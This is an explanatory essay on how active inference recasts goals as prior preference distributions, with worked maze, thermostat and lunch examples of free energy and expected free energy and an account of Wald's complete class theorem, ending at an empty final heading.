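# Goals as Prior Preferences: How Active Inference Recasts Desire as Prediction

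## Beliefs, desires and agents that minimise prediction error

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it, chiefly as an account of the brain. It holds that an agent does all three by reducing the mismatch between its observations and a probabilistic model of what produces them. Most theories of decision give an agent a picture of how the world works and a separate reward or utility that ranks some results above others. Active inference has no separate reward. It represents what the agent wants as a probability distribution over what the agent expects to observe, so wanting coffee becomes, in the mathematics, a kind of prediction that one will taste coffee.

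### Belief and desire

People ordinarily explain an action by what someone believes and wants. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), give the example of a rat that pulls a lever because it believes food will follow and because it is hungry. The belief or the hunger alone would not explain the pull. A belief represents what is likely and a desire represents what the agent wants. Neither determines the other, so two farmers can agree that it will rain tomorrow and disagree about whether that is good news.

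Decision theory represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, and multiplies them. Suppose the left lever gives a large pellet, worth 10 units of utility to the rat, with probability 0.3, and the right lever gives a small pellet, worth 4, with probability 0.9. The left lever has an expected utility of 3 and the right lever 3.6, so the rat should pull the right one. It would switch to the left lever if it learned that this lever gives a pellet half the time, which raises the lever's expected utility to 5, or if it came to like large pellets more, at 15 units, which raises it to 4.5. The first is a change of belief and the second a change of desire, though an onlooker would see the same switch. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, also keeps probabilities and values separate.

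The claim that action needs both belief and desire goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He argued that reasoning discovers connections, above all between causes and effects, and that a connection between two things does not move anyone who is indifferent to both. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market; the arithmetic alone would not motivate him. Beliefs can still change desires. If someone convinces Hume that a fruit he longs for tastes bad, he stops longing for it. But reason can neither justify nor condemn a desire that rests on no false belief and leads to no badly chosen means, which is why he could write that it would not be contrary to reason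 to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger.

This view developed into what philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) defines it as the theory that explaining purposeful action takes both beliefs and desires, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires can motivate. The paper uses "desire" broadly, for anything from thirst to the judgement that an act would be admirable.

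Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could end up identical. Suppose both lists include "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record, while the shopper has made a mistake in what he did, which it would be foolish to correct by crossing out "butter" on his list. Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia entry on the book, also titled *Intention*, describes the detective as removing the mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper by altering the contents of his basket.

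A belief, on the standard reading, is like the detective's record: when it does not match the world, the agent should change the belief. A desire is like the shopping list: when it does not match the world, the agent should, other things being equal, change the world. The "should" matters because people do cling to false beliefs and give up on desires. Anscombe herself did not draw this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* notes that the passage does not mention beliefs or desires, that she was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, and that the reading in terms of belief and desire begins with John Searle in 1975. Still, even Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, treat that reading as the most influential modern form of Hume's claim.

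### The agent and its model

An active inference agent never has direct access to the state of the world. It receives *observations* (a patch of colour, a taste, a reading from a sensor), and the *hidden states* that produce them it has to infer. For this it uses a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden states change and how they give rise to observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write its simplest form as a joint probability of an observation *o* and a state *s*:

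P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s)

The first factor is the probability of the observation if the state holds. The second is the agent's *prior*, the probability it gives to the state before the observation.

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses the example of a subject who starts in the middle of a maze with one arm to the left and one to the right. One of the arms probably holds a reward, and a cue at a fourth location shows which. Once in an arm, the subject has to stay there. There are eight hidden states, because the subject can be in any of four places and the reward can be on either side, and there are seven possible observations. The *A matrix* gives the probability of each observation (row) in each hidden state (column). The table below shows part of this matrix, omitting the right arm, with the chance of finding a reward in the correct arm set at 0.9 for illustration.

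| Observation | In the middle | At the cue, reward left | At the cue, reward right | In left arm, reward left | In left arm, reward right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Middle" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue points left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue points right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward in left arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No reward in left arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The *B matrix* holds the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to the next, with a separate matrix for each action. Under the matrix for "go left", the subject moves from the middle to the left arm with certainty, and the reward stays on the same side. Models of this type usually have two more parts, which *Simulating Emotions* labels D (expectations about the starting state) and E (habits).

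Given A, B and D, the agent can use Bayes' rule to learn from what it sees. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the agent starts out believing that the reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If it goes straight into the left arm and finds nothing, the probability that the reward was on the left falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because the left arm is nine times as likely to be empty when the reward is on the right. If it visits the cue first and the cue points left, that probability rises to 1.

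For models of any size the exact calculation is too expensive, since it means summing over every state that could have produced the observation. The agent therefore keeps an approximate distribution over states, Q(s), and improves it by lowering a quantity that Friston calls *variational free energy*:

F = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's approximation is from the exact Bayesian answer, and it is zero when the two match. The second term is the *surprise* of the observation, which is large when the model gave that observation a low probability. For instance, after a cue pointing left, an empty left arm has a probability of 0.1 and a surprise of about 2.3; without the cue, its probability is 0.5 and its surprise about 0.7. Better inference can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second. To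 reduce surprise without changing its model, the agent has to act to get different observations.

### Two ways to remove an error

Much of the literature describes the same process in terms of *prediction error*, the difference between the input an agent predicts and the input it gets. Philosophers often call the wider family of theories based on this idea "predictive processing", although *A tale of two densities* argues that writers have misunderstood active inference by conflating it with its more brain-centred relatives. This section concerns what the theories share. When a model represents uncertainty with bell-shaped distributions, lowering free energy largely means lowering prediction errors, each weighted by its *precision*.

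Precision is the inverse of expected variance, so a precise signal is one the agent expects to be reliable. Someone steps into a bath expecting it to be 38 degrees, but their skin registers 34. If they give the prediction a precision of 1 and the skin a precision of 3, the best estimate is the weighted average, (1 × 38 + 3 × 34) / 4, or 35 degrees, and they conclude that the bath is cooler than they thought. If the weights are swapped, the estimate is 37, only one degree below their prediction. Yon and colleagues stress that the weighting is zero-sum, so putting more weight on the prediction means putting less on the evidence.

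A bather who predicts water at 38°C and finds it cooler can remove most of the error by revising the prediction, which is perception. The bather can also reduce the error through action, by keeping the prediction and turning on the hot tap until the skin registers 38°C. The theory explains bodily movement in the same way. To pick up a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already closed around it, gives that prediction high precision, and lets reflexes move the arm until the sensations arrive. An *optimistic prior* is a favourable prediction that the agent keeps fixed and makes true by acting.

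This resembles Anscombe's two lists, except that the bath example has only one list, which serves as a record or an order depending on its weight.

### How goals entered the theory

An agent that cared only about avoiding prediction error could walk into a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and be right until it died. The *dark room objection* is that prediction alone does not explain why people want to leave such a room.

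Defenders of the theory reply that surprise is always relative to a model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, agents have prior beliefs, some of them innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and most creatures would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about human beings but allows that bats might differ. The reply explains why people leave the room, but it requires some expectations that do not simply summarise experience. A prisoner who has spent a month in a cellar has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark. If an expectation of daylight drives him to the door, it must have some other source and survive a month of evidence against it.

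In the maze this extra item is the *C matrix* (here a single column of numbers), which holds the agent's *preference distribution*. Like a forecast, C has an entry for each observation. The subject in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* strongly prefers a reward and strongly dislikes an arm without one, so C might put a total probability of 0.8 on the two rewarded observations and only 0.02 on the two empty arms, with the remainder spread over the middle and the cue. These numbers describe the subject rather than the maze, so a different subject in the same maze could have a different C. Sajid and colleagues present this as an advantage. They treat a reward as one more observation, whose value depends on the agent, whereas reinforcement learning usually treats that value as part of the environment.

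The agent uses C to compare plans, which the literature calls policies. For each plan, it uses B to predict where it will end up and A to predict what it will then observe, and it favours plans whose predicted observations are close to C. Going straight to an arm gives the subject an even chance of a reward, while visiting the cue and then following it gives a chance of 0.9, so the subject goes to the cue first. The agent ranks plans by their *expected free energy*, a score that also favours plans that reduce uncertainty.

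In active inference, a desired outcome is one that the agent expects, before any evidence, to bring about. Friston and colleagues put it almost in those words in 2015, in a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, and Parr, Pezzulo and Friston concede in their 2022 textbook that the idea will look strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning. Even sympathisers can be loose in their wording. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes goals as the outcomes we "expect (hope)" to reach, which blurs the distinction between expecting and hoping that matters to a Humean.

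Much of the strangeness comes from the word "belief", which in this literature means any probability distribution that the agent encodes, also called a *Bayesian belief*. The agent need not be conscious of it, be willing to assert it, or be obliged to give it up when the evidence goes against it. Junker and colleagues stress this last point, arguing that whether a distribution should fit the world or the world should fit it depends on how the agent uses it. The subject in the maze can therefore give a reward a probability of 0.5, as a forecast of what going straight to the left arm would yield, and a probability of 0.8 in C. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, because the subject uses the first to predict what a plan will lead to and the second to judge the plan. Whether this account still leaves a place for desire is disputed, and Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the division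 between belief and desire unnecessary.

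## How a goal is written as a probability distribution

Friston and his colleagues have written goals as probability distributions in two ways. From about 2009, they gave the agent an optimistic prior about its own body or situation, which its movements then made true. In 2013, they had the agent score each plan by how closely its predicted results match a preference distribution, and in 2015 they replaced that score with expected free energy. Plan scoring is now the usual method, though prediction still turns the chosen plan into movement.

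### A prediction that the body makes true

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, started from the fact that an animal can survive in only a small part of the range of states it might enter. A fish, for example, can't survive out of water. If the animal's generative model gives high probability to the states in which the animal survives, then keeping surprise low also keeps it alive. The paper argued that such agents can learn the behaviour that reinforcement learning would produce, without using reward or value.

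Body temperature is the simplest case. Suppose the model predicts 37°C and the sensors read 36°C. With bell-shaped distributions, and leaving out terms that neither perception nor action can change, free energy is

F = ½ [ p × (m − 37)² + q × (y − m)² ]

Here *m* is the agent's estimate of its temperature, *y* is the reading, and *p* and *q* are the precisions of the prediction and of the sensors. Let *p* be 100 and *q* be 1. Perception adjusts *m*, and the best value is the weighted average, (100 × 37 + 1 × 36) / 101, or 36.99. Free energy is then 0.495, the lowest that perception alone can reach. Almost all of it comes from the gap between the estimate and the reading, so reducing it further requires changing the reading. The body does this by shivering and narrowing the blood vessels in the skin. The prediction of 37°C in effect acts as a thermostat's set point, and free energy falls to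 0.124 when the reading reaches 36.5 and to zero at 37.

The prediction works as a goal because its precision is high. If *p* were 0.01, the estimate would settle at 36.01 and free energy at about 0.005. The agent would accept that it was cold and gain almost nothing by shivering. But the same high precision makes the agent's estimate of its own temperature wrong by almost a degree when shivering starts.

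In the 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues built an agent whose model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a path that loops around two centres forever without repeating itself. In the agent's actual surroundings, any motion died away to rest. But the model allowed for random deviations of only about 0.00034, tiny compared with the movements it predicted, so the agent could not treat the mismatch as noise and had to move. It traced the loops, and kept tracing them almost unchanged when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, it only drifted around the resting point. The model contained nothing about the agent's own actions; it produced predictions, and the agent moved in whatever way reduced the error between those predictions and what it sensed.

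A reflex of this kind responds to an error that already exists. It can explain shivering, but it hardly explains why someone packs a coat in the morning for a cold evening. The *mountain car*, a standard test problem in control theory, raises the same difficulty. A car has to park partway up a hill, but its engine is too weak for the slope, so it must first back away to get a run at it. A car that predicted being at the parking place and pushed towards it would stall. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao) solved the problem by giving the car a policy that predicted its motion, and the car then acted to fulfil those predictions. The car did not have to learn how valuable each position was. However, the designers supplied a cost function, so the goal did not begin as a prediction.

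### Replacing costs with priors

Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague addressed this in a 2012 paper on optimal control "without cost functions" (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) covers the same scheme. The scheme has two forms, which differ in how much of the problem someone has to solve beforehand.

One method puts the reward into the prior over *transitions*, the moves from one state to the next. In a problem with known states, actions and rewards, ordinary methods can find the best action in every state. The moves this policy produces are then written into the agent's model as the moves it expects to make. The agent infers its current state, predicts the next one, and picks the action most likely to yield the observation it predicts. Because it expects only the moves of an optimal agent, it behaves like one, and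 it avoids low-reward states because they are surprising. The agent's own calculations no longer involve reward, but someone had to maximise reward first to find the right prior.

The paper also claimed that priors can specify behaviour that rewards cannot. A value function over states can only describe motion towards higher value, so it cannot describe a runner lapping a track, whose value would have to keep rising yet end each lap where it started. A prior over transitions can describe the lap by giving high probability to each next step round the track. Friston and colleagues thought that nearly all real movement, including walking and handwriting, has a circulating part of this sort. The argument does not apply to theories in which reward can also depend on the movement.

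The other form needs much less preparation, because no one has to find the best policy first. It puts one prior on the *terminal state*, the state at the end of the task, and another on the actions, which acts as a penalty on effort. The agent's model then contains *control states*, its own representation of what it might do. The model runs backwards in time, giving the probability of each earlier state from the one after it, which makes it easy to start from the desired end. Given its current state and the assumption that it will finish on the parking place, the agent infers which sequence of pushes must lie in between. The paper used the mountain car here too, with time cut into two-second steps and five strengths of push, from hard left to hard right. The car already knew the physics and had to work out its route in a single attempt.

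In *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues extended this approach to scoring plans. For each plan, the agent compares the distribution over final states that the plan would probably lead to with the distribution it desires. The smaller the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the more probable the plan. They equated the *utility* of a final state with the logarithm of its probability in the desired distribution. Because no probability exceeds one, every utility is zero or negative.

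### Expected free energy

The 2013 score had no term for how informative the agent's observations would be. The score that replaced it did. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference: A Process Theory*, trace it to a 2015 paper by Friston, Francesco Rigoli and others, and call it the expected free energy of a plan π:

G(π) = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E<sub>Q(s | π)</sub>[H[P(o | s)]]

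Q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and C(o) is its preference distribution. The divergence between them is the *risk*, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows quickly when the plan is likely to produce an outcome that is very improbable under C. The second term is the *ambiguity*. It is the entropy H of the observations in each state, averaged over the states the plan might lead to. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the outcome is certain. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues use a noisy discotheque as an example of high ambiguity, because it is hard to tell what is going on from what one hears there. In a simulation in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the ambiguity term draws the agent towards places with food, since it can best resolve its uncertainty about its surroundings there.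 For a plan of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

The formula changes the free energy of the previous section in two ways. It averages over observations the agent has not made yet, because the agent is judging the future, and it replaces the agent's forecast of its observations with the preference distribution. *EcoNet* (2025), an active inference system that plans household energy use, makes this replacement explicitly.

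The same quantity has a second form:

G(π) = − I(s; o | π) − E<sub>Q(o | π)</sub>[log C(o)]

The first term is minus the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. The second is minus the expected log preference, which plays the part of expected utility. A good plan therefore teaches the agent something and also tends to produce outcomes it likes. The two forms are equivalent because the risk is the sum of minus the entropy of the predicted observations and minus their expected log preference. Information gain equals that entropy minus the ambiguity, so adding the ambiguity to the risk gives minus the information gain and leaves the log preference term unchanged. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes risk and ambiguity as each containing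 half of the information gain. The equality is exact when the agent's beliefs are exact, and approximate otherwise.

As a test, suppose that in the maze from the previous section C gives 0.4 to a reward in each arm, 0.01 to each empty arm, and 0.06 to each of the other three observations (the middle, the cue pointing left and the cue pointing right). The table gives the scores for the subject's first move, using natural logarithms.

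| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the left arm | 2.068 | 0.325 | 0.368 | −2.761 | 2.393 |
| To the cue | 2.120 | 0 | 0.693 | −2.813 | 2.120 |
| Stay in the middle | 2.813 | 0 | 0 | −2.813 | 2.813 |

The subject would narrowly favour the arm on preference alone, but it goes to the cue because the cue settles which side the reward is on, while a visit to the arm leaves some doubt. Once the cue has pointed left, the left arm scores 1.29 and the right arm 4.24, so the choice is clear. The subject still has to plan again at that point. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that the standard formula scores only fixed sequences of actions, which excludes plans like "go to the cue and then do what it indicates". The formula therefore counts the cue's value only as information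 gain.

Models that learn usually have a third term, *novelty*, for what the agent would learn about its own model rather than about the present state. A subject who did not know how reliable the arms were could visit one to learn the 0.9 in the A matrix. Some papers, including *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, attach the preference to hidden states instead of observations.

### From scores to choices

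The agent turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, a function that makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

The sum runs over all the plans the agent considers, and γ is a precision. At γ = 0 every plan is equally likely. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), an agent with high precision almost always takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy, and one with very low precision explores at random. Once it starts acting, the agent also gives more weight to plans that fit what it has observed, as *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains.

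The softmax gives the agent's prior belief that it will follow plans with low expected free energy. Sajid and colleagues defend this by contradiction. If an agent that reduces free energy expected to follow plans that do not reduce it, it would act on that expectation and so would not be an agent that reduces free energy. They accept that the argument leaves open how to measure the free energy of outcomes that have not happened. Millidge and colleagues proposed a version that subtracts the ambiguity, and agents built on it do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the ambiguity because they want to model curious creatures. That is a fair reason, but it means that an agent's curiosity follows from the choice of formula and not from the general principle that agents reduce free energy. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) also warns that it is not strictly correct to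 describe G, as is usually done, as the free energy that the agent expects to register in future.

The last step, movement, uses the 2009 mechanism again. In the 2017 paper by Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, the agent forecasts its next observation by averaging its plans' predictions, weighted by each plan's probability. Reflexes then bring that observation about. The forecast leans towards preferred outcomes because the probable plans do, so the paper still describes action as fulfilling optimistic predictions. But the agent now updates the prediction at every step, whereas in the temperature example it stayed at 37°C.

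### From reward to preference

Someone who already has a reward function can turn it into a preference distribution with another softmax. For a reward r(o) attached to each outcome,

C(o) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′))

Taking logarithms gives log C(o) = β r(o) − log Z, where Z is the sum in the denominator and is the same for every outcome. When β is 1, the log preference is the reward minus a constant. Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014), in *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, used this formula to set players' preferences over the results of a simulated trust game.

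Consider someone choosing where to have lunch. A good meal has a reward of 2, a dull meal 0 and an upset stomach −2. With β = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52, so C is about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A new restaurant offers even odds of a good meal or a dull one. The canteen always serves a dull one. The diner can tell exactly what kind of meal they have had, so there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy reduces to the divergence from C, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Using the unrounded probabilities:

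G(restaurant) = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.87) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.12) ≈ 0.45

G(canteen) = 1 × log(1 / 0.12) ≈ 2.14

With γ = 1, the diner picks the restaurant with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.69)), or just under 85% of the time. The canteen is never the better choice, so the diner picks it the other 15% or so of the time only because the choice is partly random. Raising γ to 2 cuts the canteen's share to about 3%.

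The parameter β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how sharply the preferences separate good outcomes from bad ones. The table repeats the lunch example for four values of β.

| β | C(good meal) | C(dull meal) | C(upset stomach) | G(restaurant) | G(canteen) | Restaurant chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.21 | 1.41 | 77% |
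| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 | 2.31 | 6.00 | 98% |

At β = 0 the diner has no preferences and still goes to the restaurant two times in three, because its varied outcomes are closer to a flat distribution than a certain dull meal is. The same effect adds to the restaurant's lead at every other value of β. A diner who compared only expected rewards, 1 against 0, would choose the restaurant 73% of the time at β = 1. Whether this effect makes such agents match a distribution instead of maximising reward is disputed. As β grows, nearly all of the probability moves to the good meal. Even the restaurant's score gets worse at β = 3, because its 50% chance of a dull meal is then far from what the diner prefers.

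Adding a constant to every reward leaves C unchanged. Rewards of 102, 100 and 98 give the same C as rewards of 2, 0 and −2, because the extra 100 multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, exp(100β), which cancels. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that preferences depend only on differences in utility, which is also true in expected utility theory. An agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected reward will choose the same lunch if all its rewards double, but here doubling the rewards sharpens C, just as doubling β would. A modeller who copies a reward function into C therefore has to decide what its units mean, because a 2-point difference in reward has no definite effect on C until β is fixed.

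Raising either β or γ makes choices more decisive, so the two are easy to confuse. For Moutoussis and colleagues, β is a person's sensitivity to reward and belongs to the preferences, while γ is the person's confidence that the available plans will lead to the outcomes they prefer. A diner who cares a lot about food but has no idea which restaurants are good has a high β and a low γ. Moutoussis and colleagues object that many models of choice use a single noise parameter, which lumps together mistakes, deliberate exploration and weak preferences. They would estimate β from separate tests, while the agent infers γ from its situation as it goes along. Sajid and colleagues use β differently, for the temperature over plans, which is the inverse of γ.

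The translation also works in reverse. If a preference distribution gives every outcome a nonzero probability, its logarithm can serve as a reward. Sajid and colleagues grant that the distinction between rewards and preference distributions is in one sense false. Friston, Adams and Montague had already gone further in 2012, linking the replacement of rewards by priors to the complete class theorem.

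## The complete class theorem and the claim that any reward can become a prior

The complete class theorem is a result in statistics about which decision procedures are worth considering. Abraham Wald published a version of it in 1947, and Lawrence Brown published one for problems with finitely many possible observations in 1981. Roughly, if no alternative to a procedure does at least as well in every case and better in some, then that procedure is the best one for someone with suitable prior beliefs. Friston and other advocates of active inference cite the theorem to argue that an agent doesn't need reward because a prior can take its place, but the theorem supports a much weaker claim.

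### Rules, risks and states of nature

Someone leaving home has to decide whether to take an umbrella. It will either rain or stay dry. Wald's framework treats these as *states of nature*, which the person cannot affect, and assigns a number, the *loss*, to each combination of state and act. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, so its loss is 1 in either state. Going without it has a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Before choosing, the person hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either state.

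A *decision rule* fixes what to do after each possible observation. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four rules. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its average loss when that state is true. For example, following the forecast has a risk of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 in rain, because the forecast is wrong on one rainy day in five and the person gets wet.

| Rule | Risk in rain | Risk when dry |
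|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the forecast | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Never take the umbrella | 4 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 3.4 | 0.8 |

In both states, doing the opposite of the forecast has a higher risk than following it. The other three rules are *admissible*, which means that no rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. To choose among them, the person needs a view on how likely rain is. If they give rain a prior probability of 0.3, they can average each rule's two risks with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The average risk is 0.62 for following the forecast, 1 for always taking the umbrella and 1.2 for never taking it. The rule with the lowest average is the *Bayes rule* for that prior.

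*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) shows that, under weak conditions, for every decision rule there is a Bayes rule for some prior whose risk is no greater in any state. It follows that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. If a rule is admissible, the corresponding Bayes rule cannot have lower risk in any state, so the two have identical risks. They therefore have the same average risk under the prior, which makes the admissible rule a Bayes rule too.

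The loss stays fixed throughout. Whether a rule is admissible depends on the loss, and the prior the theorem provides is a distribution over states of nature, in this case rain and dry.

### Where the prior comes from

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, give a proof that can be drawn on a graph. The horizontal axis is the risk in rain and the vertical axis is the risk when dry, so each rule is a point. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between always taking the umbrella and following the forecast has risks halfway between those of the two rules, 1.3 in rain and 0.6 when dry. Biased coins give the other points on the line between them. The set of attainable points, called the *risk set*, therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it *convex*. In the umbrella problem it is a parallelogram with the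 four rules at its corners.

Better rules lie further down and to the left. If a rule is admissible, the region below and to the left of its point contains no other attainable point. That region is convex too, and it touches the risk set only at the point itself, so a straight line can pass between the two. (With more than two states the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane.) The line has the equation

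w₁ × (risk in rain) + w₂ × (risk when dry) = constant

and the risk set lies on the side where the weighted sum is larger. Neither weight can be negative. If w₁ were, then lowering the risk in rain would raise the sum, and points far enough to the left would end up on the wrong side of the line. One can therefore rescale the weights so that they add up to one, and they become a probability distribution over rain and dry. Every other attainable point has a weighted sum at least as large as that of the admissible rule, so the admissible rule is the Bayes rule for those probabilities.

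The slope of the line gives the prior. A line through the corner for following the forecast can have any slope from −4/3, the slope of the edge leading to "always take the umbrella", to −1/12, the slope of the edge leading to "never take the umbrella". These slopes correspond to a 57% and an 8% chance of rain, and following the forecast is optimal for every prior between them. Even an observer who knew the person's losses exactly could learn from this rule only that the person's prior lay in this range.

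### Conditions and limits

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's proof requires the states of nature to form a compact set, such as a finite list or an interval that includes its endpoints. The risk of each rule must vary continuously with the state, and the risk set must include its lower boundary, so that an actual rule achieves each point on it. The umbrella problem meets all these conditions.

A familiar problem that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions is estimating a quantity that could be any number from one reading with a bell-shaped error, under squared-error loss. Reporting the reading is admissible, but no prior makes it optimal, because a prior pulls the estimate towards the values it favours. Suppose the reading has a variance of 1 and the prior is a bell curve around zero. With a prior variance of 9 the best estimate is 0.9 times the reading, and with a variance of 99 it is 0.99 times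 the reading. As the prior variance grows, the best estimate approaches the reading but never equals it. According to Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, admissible rules in many of the more general cases are either limits of this kind or optimal under weights that add up to infinity.

A rule can be a limit of Bayes rules and still be inadmissible. When there are three or more quantities to estimate, each with its own reading, reporting the readings is such a limit, but the James–Stein estimator has a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. It multiplies all the readings by 1 − (d − 2)/S, where d is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared readings, so five readings whose squares sum to 10 would each be multiplied by 0.7. Other rules improve on the James–Stein estimator. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi use this case to show how hard it can be to tell whether a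 rule is admissible. Since even an estimate as natural as the raw reading can be inadmissible, we should not assume that an animal's habits are admissible.

Even when the conditions hold, the prior can be strange. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and estimates its chance of landing heads as the share of heads, with squared error again as the loss. This rule is admissible, so some prior makes it optimal. But after ten tails the rule gives an estimate of exactly zero, which is optimal only if the prior gives no probability to coins that can land both ways. Under such a prior, three heads in ten tosses is impossible, so the prior provides no reason to estimate 0.3 rather than 0.9 in that case.

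Brown's (1981) *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* covers most estimation problems with a finite set of possible observations. His method works in steps, each of which finds the Bayes rules for a suitably modified version of the problem. In the coin example, a further step would supply a prior for the mixed results that the earlier prior ruled out. Explaining an admissible rule completely can therefore take several priors, used one after another. Brown also showed that if the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, the rules his method describes form the smallest complete class.

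### Trading belief against loss

The theorem assumes a fixed loss, but the same choices can come from a different loss paired with a different prior. In the umbrella problem without the forecast, suppose the probability of rain is 0.30. The average loss is 1 with the umbrella and 1.2 without it, so the person takes it. A second person, who has half the loss in rain for both acts but puts the probability of rain at about 0.46, also takes it.

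| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, in rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Umbrella, when dry | 1 | 1 |
| No umbrella, in rain | 4 | 2 |
| No umbrella, when dry | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of rain | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Average loss with the umbrella | 1 | 0.77 |
| Average loss without it | 1.2 | 0.92 |

Both of the second person's averages are 10/13 of the first person's, so the order is unchanged. An act's average loss is the sum, over states, of the state's probability times the act's loss in that state, so only these products affect the order. The second person has half the loss in rain and double the odds of rain, 6 to 7 instead of 3 to 7, so multiplying odds by loss gives the same products for both people. Rescaling the odds into probabilities that add up to one then multiplies every average by the same factor. The order would also be unchanged if they had other acts to choose from,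 or if both heard the same forecast.

This exchange makes it hard to infer someone's preferences from their choices. Some theories derive a person's probabilities and utilities from axioms about choice. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that in such a theory the prior is unique only if a given result has the same utility in every state. The first person meets that condition, since carrying an umbrella annoys them equally in any weather. The second person doesn't, since they mind carrying it less in the rain. The axioms don't exclude the second person, and unless we add an assumption that does, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

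In a simple case, the exchange can make a choice look almost like a pure prediction. Only the differences between losses within a state affect the choice, so we can subtract the smallest loss in each state. For the first person, the right act then has a loss of 0 in each state, going without an umbrella in rain has a loss of 3, and taking one when it is dry has a loss of 1. Moving the factor of 3 into the odds of rain changes them from 3 to 7 into 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56, and gives every mistake a loss of 1. The person now takes the umbrella because they think it will probably rain, and their loss specifies only that an umbrella is the right response to rain.

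With a third act, the losses matter again. Wearing a raincoat has a loss of 2 in rain and 0.5 when dry, which the same rescaling turns into 0.33 and 0.5. For someone else, the rescaled losses might be 0.6 and 0.2. Changing the probability of a state doesn't change the ratios between the losses of different acts in that state, so only a factor that every act shares in a given state can move from the loss to the prior. If the whole loss could move, every act would have the same loss and the person would have no reason to choose one over another.

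### From the theorem to "rewards are priors"

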